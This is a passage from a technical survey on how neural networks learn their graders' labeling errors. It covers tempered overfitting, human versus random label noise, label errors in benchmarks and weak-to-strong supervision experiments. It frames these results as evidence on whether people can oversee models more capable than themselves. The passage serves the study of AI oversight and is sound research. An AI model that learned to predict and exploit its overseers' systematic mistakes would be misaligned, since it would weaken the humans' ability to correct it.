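compared with a lowest possible error of $\sigma^2$. For the Laplace kernel on $d$-dimensional data, $\alpha = 1 + 1/d$, so the lasting harm is $\sigma^2/d$. It is tempered in any fixed dimension but gets smaller as the dimension grows. A kernel whose values shrink much faster, such as the Gaussian, overfits catastrophically, while regularization of a fixed strength makes the fit benign. The derivation uses approximations from statistical physics, which agreed well with simulations. Infinitely wide networks of a common type behave like the Laplace kernel, but the slope in the kernel result is usually below one, so this doesn't explain why classifiers reproduce errors at the full rate.

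### A theorem about deep networks

Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, proved a result with a slope of one for deep networks. Their networks have weights of 0 or 1 and units that are either on or off. They considered two ways to choose a network that fits all the training labels: taking the one with the fewest weights, or drawing weights at random until one fits. They assumed that a small network generates the true labels and that each label is flipped independently with probability $\varepsilon$. With enough data, both methods give an error, scored on noisy labels, close to

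$$2\varepsilon(1 - \varepsilon).$$

A network that gets the true label wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of new inputs has exactly this error, because it disagrees with a noisy label whenever only one of the two is wrong. So its error rate against correct labels is $\varepsilon$, the same as the grader's.

A counting argument, simpler than the proof, makes this less surprising. Suppose that 30 yes-or-no features describe each photograph, which allows about a billion different inputs, and that 500 of 10,000 training labels are wrong. A network would have to store about 11,200 bits to single out those 500 inputs and no others. But a function that flips the labels of a haphazard 5% of *all* inputs has about one chance in $2^{2860}$ of flipping exactly the right 500 in the training set, so it takes only about 2,860 bits to pick out a function that does. Fitting the errors therefore takes fewer bits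 if the network also gets new inputs wrong at the same rate.

If the noise depends on the input, the theorem gives only an upper bound, which is about 18% for $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The theorem also requires very wide networks with at least 16 layers, and neither way of choosing them is gradient descent. The agreement with Mallinar and colleagues' experiments makes it more plausible that tempered overfitting is common, but the theorem doesn't cover the networks in those experiments. Madhow and Wang's bound for corrupted labels is also compatible with tempered overfitting, but doesn't prove that it occurs because the bound is only an upper limit on the error.

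### Storing errors without expressing them

The small arithmetic models remain an exception. A sampler trained on Du and colleagues' data would get about 5% of new sums wrong, but their models got almost none wrong. Longer training can help in such tasks, since Liu and Lu observed grokking even when some training answers were wrong. So interpolation doesn't always make a network reproduce its grader's errors.

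Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, offers a way to describe the difference. A learner stores a wrong label if one could recover it from the trained model. It expresses the wrong label if the label affects predictions on new inputs. To measure expression, imagine retraining the learner on many fresh training sets, and let $q_k(x)$ be the share of runs in which it gives the new input $x$ the label $k$. The expressed information is the entropy of those answers,

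$$V(x) = -\sum_k q_k(x) \log_2 q_k(x),$$

which is zero if every training set leads to the same answer. A classifier that calls a given cat an object in 30% of runs has $V = 0.88$ bits there.

Nikolaou proves that all learners that fit their training labels exactly store the same amount of label noise, so differences in their accuracy must come from how much of that noise affects their predictions on new inputs. He compared five learners on an artificial task with 4,096 training examples. One feature determined the true label, 16 others were irrelevant, and noise flipped 15% of the labels. All five learners fitted essentially every training label. The last column shows how far each learner's error, measured on noisy labels, exceeds the lowest possible error.

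| Learner | Expressed information (bits) | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| Memorize-and-smooth | 0.007 | 0.1% |
| Random forest | 0.045 | 0.5% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.406 | 6.4% |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.642 | 12.5% |
| Single decision tree | 0.660 | 13.1% |

Nikolaou built the memorize-and-smooth learner to show that benign overfitting is possible. It returns the stored label when an input exactly matches a training example, and otherwise takes a majority vote among training examples that share the informative feature. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees and does far better than a single tree, as Nakkiran and Bansal's account of voting would predict. Du and colleagues' models seem to resemble the memorize-and-smooth learner, since they compute the correct sum and override it only for memorized examples. None of the five learners in the table is a neural network, so the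 comparison doesn't show which kind of overfitting a given network will have.

The measure also misses consistent labeling errors, as do the definitions of benign and tempered overfitting. Those definitions treat a label as noise only if the input leaves it uncertain, and the second birdwatcher always labels a distant raven "crow". A network that also answers "crow" after every training run has $V = 0$ on those photographs and the lowest possible error against the birdwatcher's labels. The theory would therefore class the network as benign, even though it gets every distant raven wrong.

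## How human labeling errors differ from random ones

Human graders' errors might be random, as when a birdwatcher's finger slips while recording a species, or systematic, as when a birdwatcher calls distant ravens crows. They might also be a mixture of both. Finding out which requires a dataset in which each item has both a trusted label and an ordinary grader's label.

### Relabeling CIFAR

For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), Wei, Zhu and colleagues made such a dataset by paying people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Three workers labeled each image. Workers earned three cents for every ten images, and a bonus for labeling more images than the average worker. The researchers turned away only workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern, and they treated CIFAR-10's original labels as correct.

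A single worker's label was wrong for about 18% of the images, and a majority vote among the three workers reduced this to 9%. To make a harder version, the researchers used a wrong label for every image that at least one worker had mislabeled, which made 40% of the labels wrong. They also had one worker label each training image in CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 40% of those labels were wrong.

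Haste probably contributed to the errors, since workers had only two minutes to label ten images. In an earlier project, CIFAR-10H, participants labeled the CIFAR-10 test images with no time limit, and the researchers removed inaccurate participants. About 5% of the individual labels in CIFAR-10H were wrong.

The workers' errors followed clear patterns. They often confused trucks with automobiles, and when they mislabeled an animal, they mostly chose another animal. In CIFAR-100, they labeled about a fifth of the snakes "worm" and a similar share of the worms "snake". For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common label was wrong. A few of these errors are debatable. For example, one worker chose "man" for a picture of a man holding a flatfish, which was originally labeled "flatfish".

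To see whether the patterns matter, Wei and colleagues made a synthetic copy of each set of labels. They calculated how often workers gave each label to images of each class, then drew new labels at the same rates, ignoring differences between images within a class. Trucks were labeled "automobile" as often as before, but those trucks were chosen at random. They then trained a 34-layer residual network on each version for 100 epochs. With the workers' labels, the network's test accuracy was 92.92% on CIFAR-10 and 76.70% on CIFAR-100.

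| Labels | Wrong labels | Test accuracy, human errors | Test accuracy, synthetic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, majority of three workers | 9.03% | 87.77% | 92.12% |
| CIFAR-10, one worker | 17.23% | 85.02% | 91.03% |
| CIFAR-10, wrong if any worker was wrong | 40.21% | 77.69% | 86.69% |
| CIFAR-100, one worker | 40.20% | 55.50% | 56.70% |

On CIFAR-10, a network lost about five points of accuracy when 9% of its labels were human errors that had survived a majority vote, and about six points when 40% were synthetic errors. But the network could still be more accurate than the human labels it was trained on. When trained on one worker's labels, 83% of which were correct, it classified 85% of new images correctly. When trained on a set of human labels that was only 60% correct, it classified 78% of new images correctly.

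### Why networks fit human errors more readily

People tend to mislabel images that are ambiguous or misleading, so their errors correlate with visible features. Suppose workers label a quarter of all trucks "automobile", and nearly all of those are small pickups seen from the front. If "automobile" is the most common label for such pickups, a network that can recognize them will learn to label them that way. In the synthetic copy, the errors are spread randomly across trucks, so every kind of truck has the same 25% error rate and the network has no such pattern to learn.

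Wei and colleagues tested for this dependence by using the internal representations of a network trained on the original labels to sort each class into five groups of similar-looking images. In the synthetic copy, all five groups of deer had nearly the same mix of labels, as expected. In the human data, the mix varied from group to group. This variation was larger than chance would explain for every CIFAR-10 class except automobiles, and for about half of the CIFAR-100 classes.

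The paper also counts the training images on which the network became more than 95% confident of a wrong class. This count was higher with human errors than with synthetic ones. The paper calls this memorization, but the higher count could come from memorizing single images or from learning a pattern that many mislabeled images share. The lower accuracy on new images suggests that shared patterns account for at least part of it.

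The gap on CIFAR-100 was only 1.2 points. One possible reason is that each class has a tenth as many images as in CIFAR-10, so a network has less data from which to learn when workers err. Another is that the synthetic copy preserves some of the systematic errors. If most streetcar images have the same wrong label in the human data, most of them have it in the copy too.

The training method also matters. Early-learning regularization, which Liu and colleagues developed from their work on the two phases of training, keeps a network's predictions close to its early ones. In Wei and colleagues' comparison, it raised accuracy on the CIFAR-10 version with 40% errors from 78% to 84%, and it worked slightly better with human errors than with synthetic ones. So even with human labels, a network's early predictions seem to be more accurate than its later ones on many images. This supports the structure-first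 reading, at least where people are careless more often than they are consistently wrong.

### Whether the human source matters

More recent work suggests that labeling errors do more harm when they depend on the input, and that it makes little difference whether a person made them. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) compares human labels with synthetic errors whose probability depends on the image. An eight-layer convolutional network reached 78.8% accuracy with one worker's labels, of which 17% were wrong, and 74.8% with 20% synthetic errors. When about 40% of the labels were wrong, the synthetic errors did slightly more harm, with an accuracy of 57.9% compared with 61.8% for human labels.

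An error rate is not very informative without a description of which items are mislabeled. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) found that errors did not necessarily depend more on the input when the error rate was higher. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats labeling as a measurement whose errors depend on the item, the person labeling it and the circumstances.

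*Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) disputes that realistic errors are more harmful. It argues that they lie near the boundary between classes, so a network fits them easily and its boundary moves only a little, whereas a random error on a typical image would distort the boundary more. This is plausible for a single wrong label, but many wrong labels on similar images can together move the boundary a long way. The paper uses the argument to explain why methods for handling noise gain less on real datasets than on synthetic ones, but that comparison is between different datasets. Wei and colleagues held the images and the error rates fixed, and found that human errors did more harm.

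The difference between human and random errors may not matter for some purposes. *LARP* (2025), a study of how to filter data before anyone knows which model will train on it, repeated its experiments with one worker's CIFAR-10 labels and got results similar to those with uniform noise.

### Crowdsourced errors in text

Pretrained language models might resist a grader's errors, since they have already learned a great deal about language before they are trained on the grader's labels. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, tested this on TweetNLP, a set of about 26,000 words and symbols from tweets. Experts had labeled each one with its part of speech, and a later project had collected crowdworkers' labels for the same items.

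Chong and colleagues used the disagreements to build three kinds of human error:

- *Dissenting label:* replace an expert label with any crowdworker's label that disagrees with it, chosen at random.
- *Dissenting worker:* choose one crowdworker and use all of that person's disagreements with the experts, then move on to another worker until enough labels are wrong. This preserves each person's habits.
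- *Crowd majority:* use the label that most crowdworkers gave where it differs from the experts' label. These are the errors that a vote among graders doesn't remove.

*Working with Label Errors in NLP* (2022), a summary of the research, gives the example of two crowdworkers who mistook the noun "advice" for the verb "advise". If the error had been random, the label might have been "adjective", which few people would choose.

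They then fine-tuned DeBERTa, a pretrained language model, on labels with error rates from 0% to 20%. Its accuracy against the expert labels stayed high at every error rate when the errors were random, whether uniform or drawn at realistic rates between classes. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the rate of crowd-majority errors rose.

When trained only on the crowd's majority labels, which disagree with the experts on 20.5% of the items, the model matched the experts 82.0% of the time on new text and the crowd 89.3% of the time. It matched the experts 92.8% of the time when only 5% of its training labels were wrong, mostly because of dissenting workers. If the crowd's error rate was the same on the new text as overall, the figures for majority-label training imply that the model repeated between about half and two thirds of the crowd's errors there.

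Chong and colleagues also measured how well the wrong labels fit the trained models' predictions. They compared the losses on wrong labels with the losses on correct ones, using a distance that is zero when the two distributions are identical. The last row of the table covers errors that occurred naturally in IMDB, a collection of film reviews, and that several people confirmed.

| Source of the wrong labels | Distance, TweetNLP | Distance, IMDB |
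|---|---|---|
| Uniform random errors | 5.62 | 5.04 |
| Random errors at class-dependent rates | 5.23 | 4.91 |
| Dissenting label | 4.02 | – |
| Dissenting worker | 3.44 | – |
| Crowd majority | 2.33 | – |
| Confirmed natural errors | – | 2.67 |

Random errors stand out because the model assigns them very low probability. It assigns natural errors and the crowd's shared errors probabilities much closer to those of correct labels, which makes these errors harder to catch. With 5% of labels wrong, checking the 10% of items with the highest loss uncovered 88% of the errors. With the crowd's majority labels, checking the 41% with the highest loss uncovered only 65%.

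The paper concludes that pretraining gives only limited protection against realistic errors. Its experiment fine-tuned DeBERTa, which is small by current standards, on one narrow task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current language models. Even so, *Pre-train to Gain* (2025) reports that pretraining image classifiers without labels consistently improved their results on Wei and colleagues' human labels.

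### What follows for the argument from random labels

Rolnick and colleagues' networks classified digits well with 100 random labels for each clean one. The random labels left the correct answer as the most common one for every recognizable kind of image. Human errors often don't, so this result doesn't show that a network can avoid learning the errors of a grader who is wrong 10% of the time. The structure-first reading therefore needs evidence from human errors, and the existing evidence supports it less strongly than the experiments with random noise do.

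This result supports the literal reading less than it might seem to. DeBERTa could not have memorized the crowd's labels for the new text, because it never saw them. Memorized training errors also could not have produced the agreement by causing random errors on the new text. If the model's errors had been independent of the crowd's, the two would have agreed on at most about 69% of the new items, rather than 89.3%. The model must have learned something about when the crowd errs, such as which words the crowd tends to misclassify.

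A network can learn human errors without being able to fit random labels. Even if engineers stopped it from memorizing anything, it could still learn labelers' predictable errors by the same process through which it learns correct grammar.

### Errors in well-known test sets

If networks learn their graders' habits, the effect should appear in public benchmarks, where the training and test labels usually come from the same process. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), searched for wrong labels in ten popular test sets of images, text and audio. For each set, they used a trained model to flag the items with the least plausible labels. Five Mechanical Turk workers then reviewed each flagged item, except in the two largest sets, where only a sample was reviewed. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer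 than three workers agreed with it.

About half of the flagged labels were wrong. The estimated error rate averaged 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST to about 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. These are lower bounds, because the workers saw only flagged items. For ImageNet the method found 6%, but experts who examined a sample of unflagged images judged about 16% of those labels wrong too, which brought the estimate close to 20%.

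Northcutt and colleagues then compared 34 pretrained ImageNet classifiers. Correcting the labels hardly changed their ranking on the full test set. They also scored the classifiers on only the 1,428 mislabeled images for which the workers had agreed on a replacement label. NASNet, a large network, ranked first on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on the full test set if these images made up 9% of the set instead of 2.9%.

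They report a similar reversal on CIFAR-10, where VGG-11 overtakes the larger network VGG-19. But the workers had agreed on a replacement label for only 18 images there, so a few images could decide the result.

### Do larger networks copy more?

Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks fit every pattern in the training data more closely, including the patterns in its errors. The reversal occurred on images that the networks had not trained on, so memorizing can't explain it directly. They did not test their explanation, and they name two others. Designers may have chosen the larger architectures for their scores on the original test labels, and so favored designs that happen to repeat the errors in those labels. Or larger networks may be more sensitive to the change in the mix of labels when only the test set is corrected.

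How the researchers selected the images may also have contributed. For ImageNet, a ResNet-50 flagged the images, and workers chose between the original label and a replacement based on the network's predictions. The 1,428 images are therefore ones for which a mid-sized network's predictions already favored the corrected label. This favors similar networks, and a ResNet-50 came second on the corrected labels. An image would probably not have been in the set if the ResNet-50 had repeated a labeling error that a large network avoided.

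A recent relabeling of ImageNet avoids this problem, because people re-annotated all 50,000 validation images. By that relabeling, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used it to study 103 classifiers. A ResNet-50 disagreed with the original label on a quarter of the images, and 28% of those labels were wrong. That accounts for wrong labels on about 7% of all images. The network repeated the other wrong labels, which cover about 4% of images and make up over a third of the errors. If the wrong labels had been random, it would have matched only about one in a thousand of them, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

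The same data show that networks don't learn every human error. Sixty-six classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels unanimously rejected about a fifth of the wrong ones. These figures are approximate because an earlier relabeling and the new one differ on whether ImageNet's label is right for 14% of the images.

Guo also found much smaller changes in ranking than Northcutt and colleagues did. ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of images that an earlier model failed to classify. In the part drawn from ImageNet, 32% of the images have no correct accepted label. Correcting these labels changed the best model's accuracy by about one point and moved models in the top ten by at most two places.

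*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that more capable language models tended to do better on benchmarks that the researchers had cleaned of labeling errors. This doesn't contradict Northcutt and colleagues' explanation, which depends on models having trained on labels with the same errors. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) states that condition explicitly when it argues that the reversal doesn't undermine its own rankings.

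A model can also repeat a benchmark's errors because it has seen the benchmark. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) found a reward model that agreed with wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land describes this as consistent with either test items leaking into the model's training data or developers tuning it too closely to the benchmark. Capacity alone would not explain such a gap between comparable models.

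### Correcting the training labels

The most direct test is to correct the training labels, keep the model's design the same and see whether it does better on new inputs. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) did this in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* for deciding which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence, such as whether "bank" means a riverside or an institution. They had frontier language models relabel SemCor, the standard training corpus, and retrained three older systems on the new labels. Scores rose by several points on test sets they had not relabeled.

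Errors in the original corpus had evidently made the systems perform worse on new sentences. The result doesn't show how much of the harm came from systematic errors, since removing random ones would help too. It is also less certain here than with ravens and crows that each item has one correct label. On the hardest items, three professional lexicographers often disagreed, and they agreed more when Philippov and colleagues merged closely related senses.

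Language models now do much of the labeling, and their errors can spread in the same way. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) examined a smaller model trained on a language model's labels to mark names in text. When the smaller model missed a name in new text, the language model had also erred at that spot 79% of the time. When it marked a name as the wrong type, such as a person instead of a place, the language model had also erred there 55% of the time. Some of this overlap may be because the same passages are difficult for both models. Training the smaller model on correct labels and counting how many of the shared errors remained would show how much of the overlap comes from copying.

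## What happens as models get larger

The argument about fallible graders is mostly about large language models, but most of the networks in the experiments so far were small. A larger model has more capacity and can usually learn more in pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns to predict large amounts of text. Engineers also choose how many times the model trains on the grader's labels.

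A larger model should match its grader more closely, mistakes included, if the literal reading is right, as Northcutt and colleagues suggested for image classifiers. If the structure-first reading is right, it should repeat fewer mistakes because it learns the true pattern better. A third possibility is that the outcome depends on how easily the model can predict the grader's errors from the input, and that size matters only by making those errors easier or harder to predict.

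| What increases | Literal reading | Structure-first reading | Predictability decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | Repeats more errors | Repeats fewer errors | More of the errors it can predict, fewer of the others |
| Pretraining | Repeats more errors | Repeats fewer errors | Depends on whether it teaches the model the task or the grader's habits |
| Passes over the same labels | Repeats more errors | Repeats more errors, but only after many passes | Predictable errors appear in the first pass, random ones later |

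### What a single pass can teach

Engineers often train large models on each example only once or a few times, which limits memorizing. Let $w_t$ be the weights just before the model trains on example $t$, which has input $x_t$ and label $y_t$. In the first pass, this example has not yet influenced the weights. If each example is an independent draw from the same source, the average gradient is therefore

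$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \ell(w_t;\, x_t, y_t)\big] = \nabla L_{\text{new}}(w_t),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $L_{\text{new}}$ is the average loss on new inputs with labels from the same grader. So a single pass pushes the model toward predicting the grader's labels on new inputs, and memorizing a slip of the finger doesn't help with that. From the second pass on, the weights already depend on the example and the equation no longer holds. Part of each update then goes into features peculiar to that example.

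A single pass gives no such protection against systematic errors, because learning them lowers $L_{\text{new}}$ too. Suppose the linear classifier from the example with 100 ravens sees 1,400 similar photographs once each, in batches of 100, and 20 photographs in each batch are distant ravens labeled "crow". All 20 change the same weight, and by the end of the pass the classifier calls distant ravens crows. If the 20 wrong labels in each batch are random slips instead, each one changes the weight for its own photograph once, by less than 0.01, and the classifier still gives the mislabeled birds a probability of nearly 0.8 of being ravens.

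The protection against isolated errors is incomplete. If a false sentence appears on a hundred web pages, one pass over the web trains the model on it a hundred times. A single update can also have a large effect, since one of Forouzesh and colleagues' networks adopted a wrong label after only two updates.

A larger model might need fewer passes over the training data to memorize a label. If a photograph's peculiarities show up in ten of the network's features instead of one, each update moves its answer on that photograph ten times as far. This would also speed up the learning of isolated correct labels. It would not by itself make the model repeat the grader's errors on new inputs, which the experiments below measure.

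### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied size directly. They worked at OpenAI and wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves. Since no such models were available to test, they let a small model play the part of the human grader:

1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples. This model is the weak supervisor.
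2. They fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to estimate the best performance they could expect from it. This is the ceiling.

The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in the computation used for pretraining. The researchers summarized each run by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

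$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0%, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 100%. In a side experiment on ImageNet, the supervisor was AlexNet, which was 56.6% accurate. The student was a classifier built on a vision network that had learned from unlabeled images. It reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones, so it recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between AlexNet and the ceiling, a PGR of 41.5%.

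The main experiments covered chess puzzles, the data OpenAI used to train reward models for ChatGPT, and 22 language datasets converted into yes-or-no questions.

| Task | Passes | PGR with ordinary training | As the student grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language questions | 2 | Over 20% even across very large gaps, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles (best first move) | 5 | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, over 40% across some small gaps | Falls |
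| Reward modeling (which reply a person preferred) | 1 | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Changes little |

Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every setting, so they did not simply reproduce the labels. But they usually stayed far below the ceiling, and larger students recovered more of the gap between supervisor and ceiling only on the language questions. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

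The reward-modeling result should be read differently because the "correct" label in that task is a person's choice between two replies. A student with a PGR of 100% would predict people's choices as well as the ceiling model does, including choices they would regret on reflection.

### Learning the supervisor's errors within one pass

A supervisor model always gives the same label to the same input, with no random slips, so a student with enough capacity and unlimited data could learn to reproduce all its labels, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues point out that ordinary training would then lead to perfect imitation and a performance gap recovered (PGR) of zero. Their students had limited data, so the experiments show how close the students came to perfect imitation.

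When the student and supervisor were close in size, the student's accuracy against the correct labels usually rose throughout training. When the student was much larger, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data. Memorizing can hardly explain this decline, because the student had not yet seen any example twice. The student probably first learned what the task was and then learned how the supervisor erred at it.

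Stopping each run before this decline, when the student's true accuracy was highest, would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modeling and 15 on the language questions. Someone who has only the supervisor's labels can't tell when that is. On the language questions, stopping according to the supervisor's labels gave a PGR about 10 points lower than stopping according to the correct ones.

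Stronger weight decay and dropout brought no significant improvement, although dropout had worked well against random labels in Arpit and colleagues' experiments. This makes sense if the students were learning patterns in the errors instead of memorizing them one by one.

Fine-tuning on labels from very weak supervisors made some large students worse at chess puzzles. These models could already solve many puzzles because their pretraining data included games by fairly strong players.

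The students may have kept more of the correct answer than their outputs showed. On some of the language tasks, a linear classifier trained with correct labels on a strong model's final layer reached 72% accuracy when the model had not been fine-tuned, and 78% when it had first been fine-tuned on the weak supervisor's labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Training on flawed labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the final layer, and the classifier trained after that fine-tuning was also clearly more accurate than the students' own answers.

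Burns and colleagues got much better answers on the language questions by changing the loss. They added a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer, which is equivalent to training on the mixed target

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{supervisor's label} + \alpha\cdot\text{student's own answer},$$

with $\alpha$ rising to 0.75 for the largest students. If the supervisor is certain that a bird is a crow and the student thinks it is a raven, the target then puts 75% on "raven". With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. It also slightly lowered performance for smaller students, whose own answers are less reliable. The result shows that the student's knowledge survives well enough to be useful, but it doesn't show what training on the grader's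 labels alone would do.

### How many of the student's errors are copies?

In every task, students trained in the ordinary way often agreed with their supervisors on new inputs, and in many cases they agreed more often than the supervisors were right. In those cases the students must have shared some of the supervisors' errors, because agreeing only with correct labels would have produced less agreement. Larger students shared fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity and the same training objective.

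Both results came up in the argument over item 20 of "AGI Ruin", alongside the dispute about noisy digits. In the comments on *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, John Wentworth estimated from the paper's graphs how much of a student's error comes from copying. He took a supervisor that is right on 60% of the language questions, and a student that agrees with it in 90% of the cases where it is right and 70% of the cases where it is wrong:

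| Supervisor's label | Share of questions | Student is wrong on | Points of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60% | 10% of these | 6 |
| Wrong | 40% | 70% of these | 28 |
| Total | 100% | | 34 |

Wentworth attributed the 28 points to the student learning its supervisor's predictable errors. He concluded that this was already the main limit on the student's performance.

One commenter replied that students agree with the supervisor's errors less as they get larger, so larger models were not learning more of these errors. Another objected to attributing the shared errors to the supervisor's labels. The questions have only two possible answers, so when both models get a question wrong, they give the same answer even if the student's error has a different cause. Some questions are also hard for both models, so the two would share errors even if the student had trained on correct labels. A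 student and supervisor of about the same size make nearly the same predictions anyway, so almost none of their shared errors need come from the labels.

The second objection is right, and it also weakens the first reply. Suppose a small student repeats 80% of its supervisor's errors, but would make the same errors after training on correct labels, so it has copied none of them. Suppose a large student repeats 60% of the supervisor's errors, but would make only 20% of them after training on correct labels. Agreement with the supervisor's errors is lower for the large student, but the part due to the labels has risen from zero to 40 percentage points. Falling agreement therefore doesn't show whether copying falls, though it does count against the simplest version of the literal reading, which predicts that agreement should rise.

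A rough calculation suggests that Wentworth's figure is too high but that copying matters. On some of the language tasks, the ceiling model was right 82% of the time on average. If that held in his example, the ceiling model would get 18% of questions wrong. Even if all of these were among the 28 points, correct labels would have prevented the other 10 points of error. Overall, the weak labels would raise the student's error rate by 16 points, from 18% to 34%. These figures imply a PGR of 27%, close to the median of about 25% for the smallest supervisor and largest student, so they are at least plausible together.

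To settle the question, one could train two copies of the same model on the same inputs, one (the student) with the supervisor's labels and the other with correct labels. One would then test the student on new inputs where the supervisor is wrong and the copy trained on correct labels is right. If the student is wrong on many of these, it has learned the errors from its supervisor. Two copies trained on correct labels would also disagree sometimes, so one should subtract their rate of disagreement, and then repeat the comparison for students of several sizes.

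Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) came close to making this comparison in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They used 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the language tasks, with supervisors of 1 to 3 billion weights and students of 7 to 9 billion. Where the supervisor was wrong and the model trained on correct labels was right, the student was right 71.9% of the time on average, so it repeated about 28% of these avoidable errors.

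On average, the supervisors were wrong on 20.8% of questions, the models trained on correct labels on 13.7%, and the students on 17.5%. The avoidable errors therefore covered between 7.1% and 20.8% of all questions, and by this measure the students copied roughly 2 to 6 of their 17.5 points of error. That is a much smaller share than Wentworth's 28 out of 34. But Goel and colleagues trained their students with the confidence term, which reduces copying, and their supervisors were much more accurate than the one in his example. Repeating the experiment with ordinary training and a wider range of student sizes would test both readings better.

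### Changing how easy the errors are to predict

The commenter who objected to Wentworth's attribution thought the strongest reason for doubt was in an appendix to the paper, where Burns and colleagues varied the kind of error while holding the error rate fixed. These experiments test the third possibility in the table of predictions.

In one experiment, the supervisors and the student were linear classifiers trained on a language model's internal representation of science questions. Each supervisor could use only some of the representation's features, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce any supervisor exactly. Trained on a supervisor's labels, the student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor and repeated many of its errors. When the researchers instead used correct labels with some flipped at random to match the supervisor's error rate, the student was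 much more accurate than the labels.

They also combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some labels from a supervisor that used 300 features. The student's accuracy was close to the supervisor's accuracy before the flips. So the student removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as one would expect from the example of the two birdwatchers.

In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned whole language models on labels with different patterns of errors. They flipped labels either at random, on the longest questions, on the shortest, on those where a strong model was least confident, or on those where it was most confidently right. Every set had the same share of wrong labels, but the results varied widely between patterns. When the errors fell on the longest questions, students learned them much faster than they learned a weak model's natural errors. When the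 errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training and did not learn to predict them.

Over two passes, isolated errors therefore seem to have done these pretrained models little harm on new inputs, which agrees with Chong and colleagues' results for DeBERTa. The rule about long questions did much more damage at the same error rate. Question length is irrelevant to the task but easy for a language model to detect.

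The third experiment made the supervisor's labels trivial to imitate. The researchers ended every question with a sentence that gave the supervisor's label as someone's opinion. The student could ignore this sentence and answer the question, but repeating the opinion always matched the label it was trained on. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% without the confidence term, and from about 80% to 4.6% with it.

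These results fit the third possibility better than either original reading. In the main experiments, larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors, perhaps because those errors were hard for them to predict. Burns and colleagues note that other researchers have also found it surprisingly difficult to train one model to match another's predictions, even when the model being trained has enough capacity.

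These results may not extend to human graders. The students' pretraining had not taught them to predict the mistakes of small language models, but pretraining on large amounts of human writing teaches a model a lot about how people think and err. Burns and colleagues list this as one of the main differences between their experiments and the situation they wanted to study, and say it may make their results look too good. As models get larger, they might repeat fewer of a small model's errors but more of a person's.

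They also note that the pretraining data contained human discussion of many of the test tasks, so the students may already have been trained on good answers to similar questions. A model asked to do something no person can do well would have no such examples to learn from. The ImageNet experiment partly addresses this worry, since its vision networks were pretrained without class labels and still outperformed AlexNet.

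### Why a student can outperform its supervisor

Theorists have proposed several explanations for these gains, and they differ on which errors a student can avoid. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyzes three of these explanations in simple models.

One applies to ridge regression, which fits a linear function to data while penalizing large weights. A parameter $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the supervisor learns from $n$ examples with $d$ features each, and its labels contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the best value for the supervisor is

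$$\lambda^* = \sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n}.$$

A supervisor with a penalty below $\lambda^*$ fits some of the noise in its own training labels and passes it on to the student. A student with a well-chosen penalty can remove part of that noise and outperform the supervisor. If the supervisor's penalty is at $\lambda^*$ or above, no student of this type can do better. When the student has more features than examples, it can outperform only some supervisors, and its own penalty must be neither too weak nor too strong.

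In the second mechanism, the student's penalty suits the task better because it is heavier on features that matter less. Better pretraining could produce such a penalty. A student with this penalty can outperform even a supervisor with the best possible $\lambda$.

The third mechanism concerns two-layer networks and a task with an easy part specific to that task and a hard part common to many tasks. The supervisor learns only the easy part. The student already knows the hard part from pretraining and retains it while learning the easy part from the supervisor's labels. This is close to Burns and colleagues' starting idea that a weak supervisor only needs to show a strong model which of its abilities to use.

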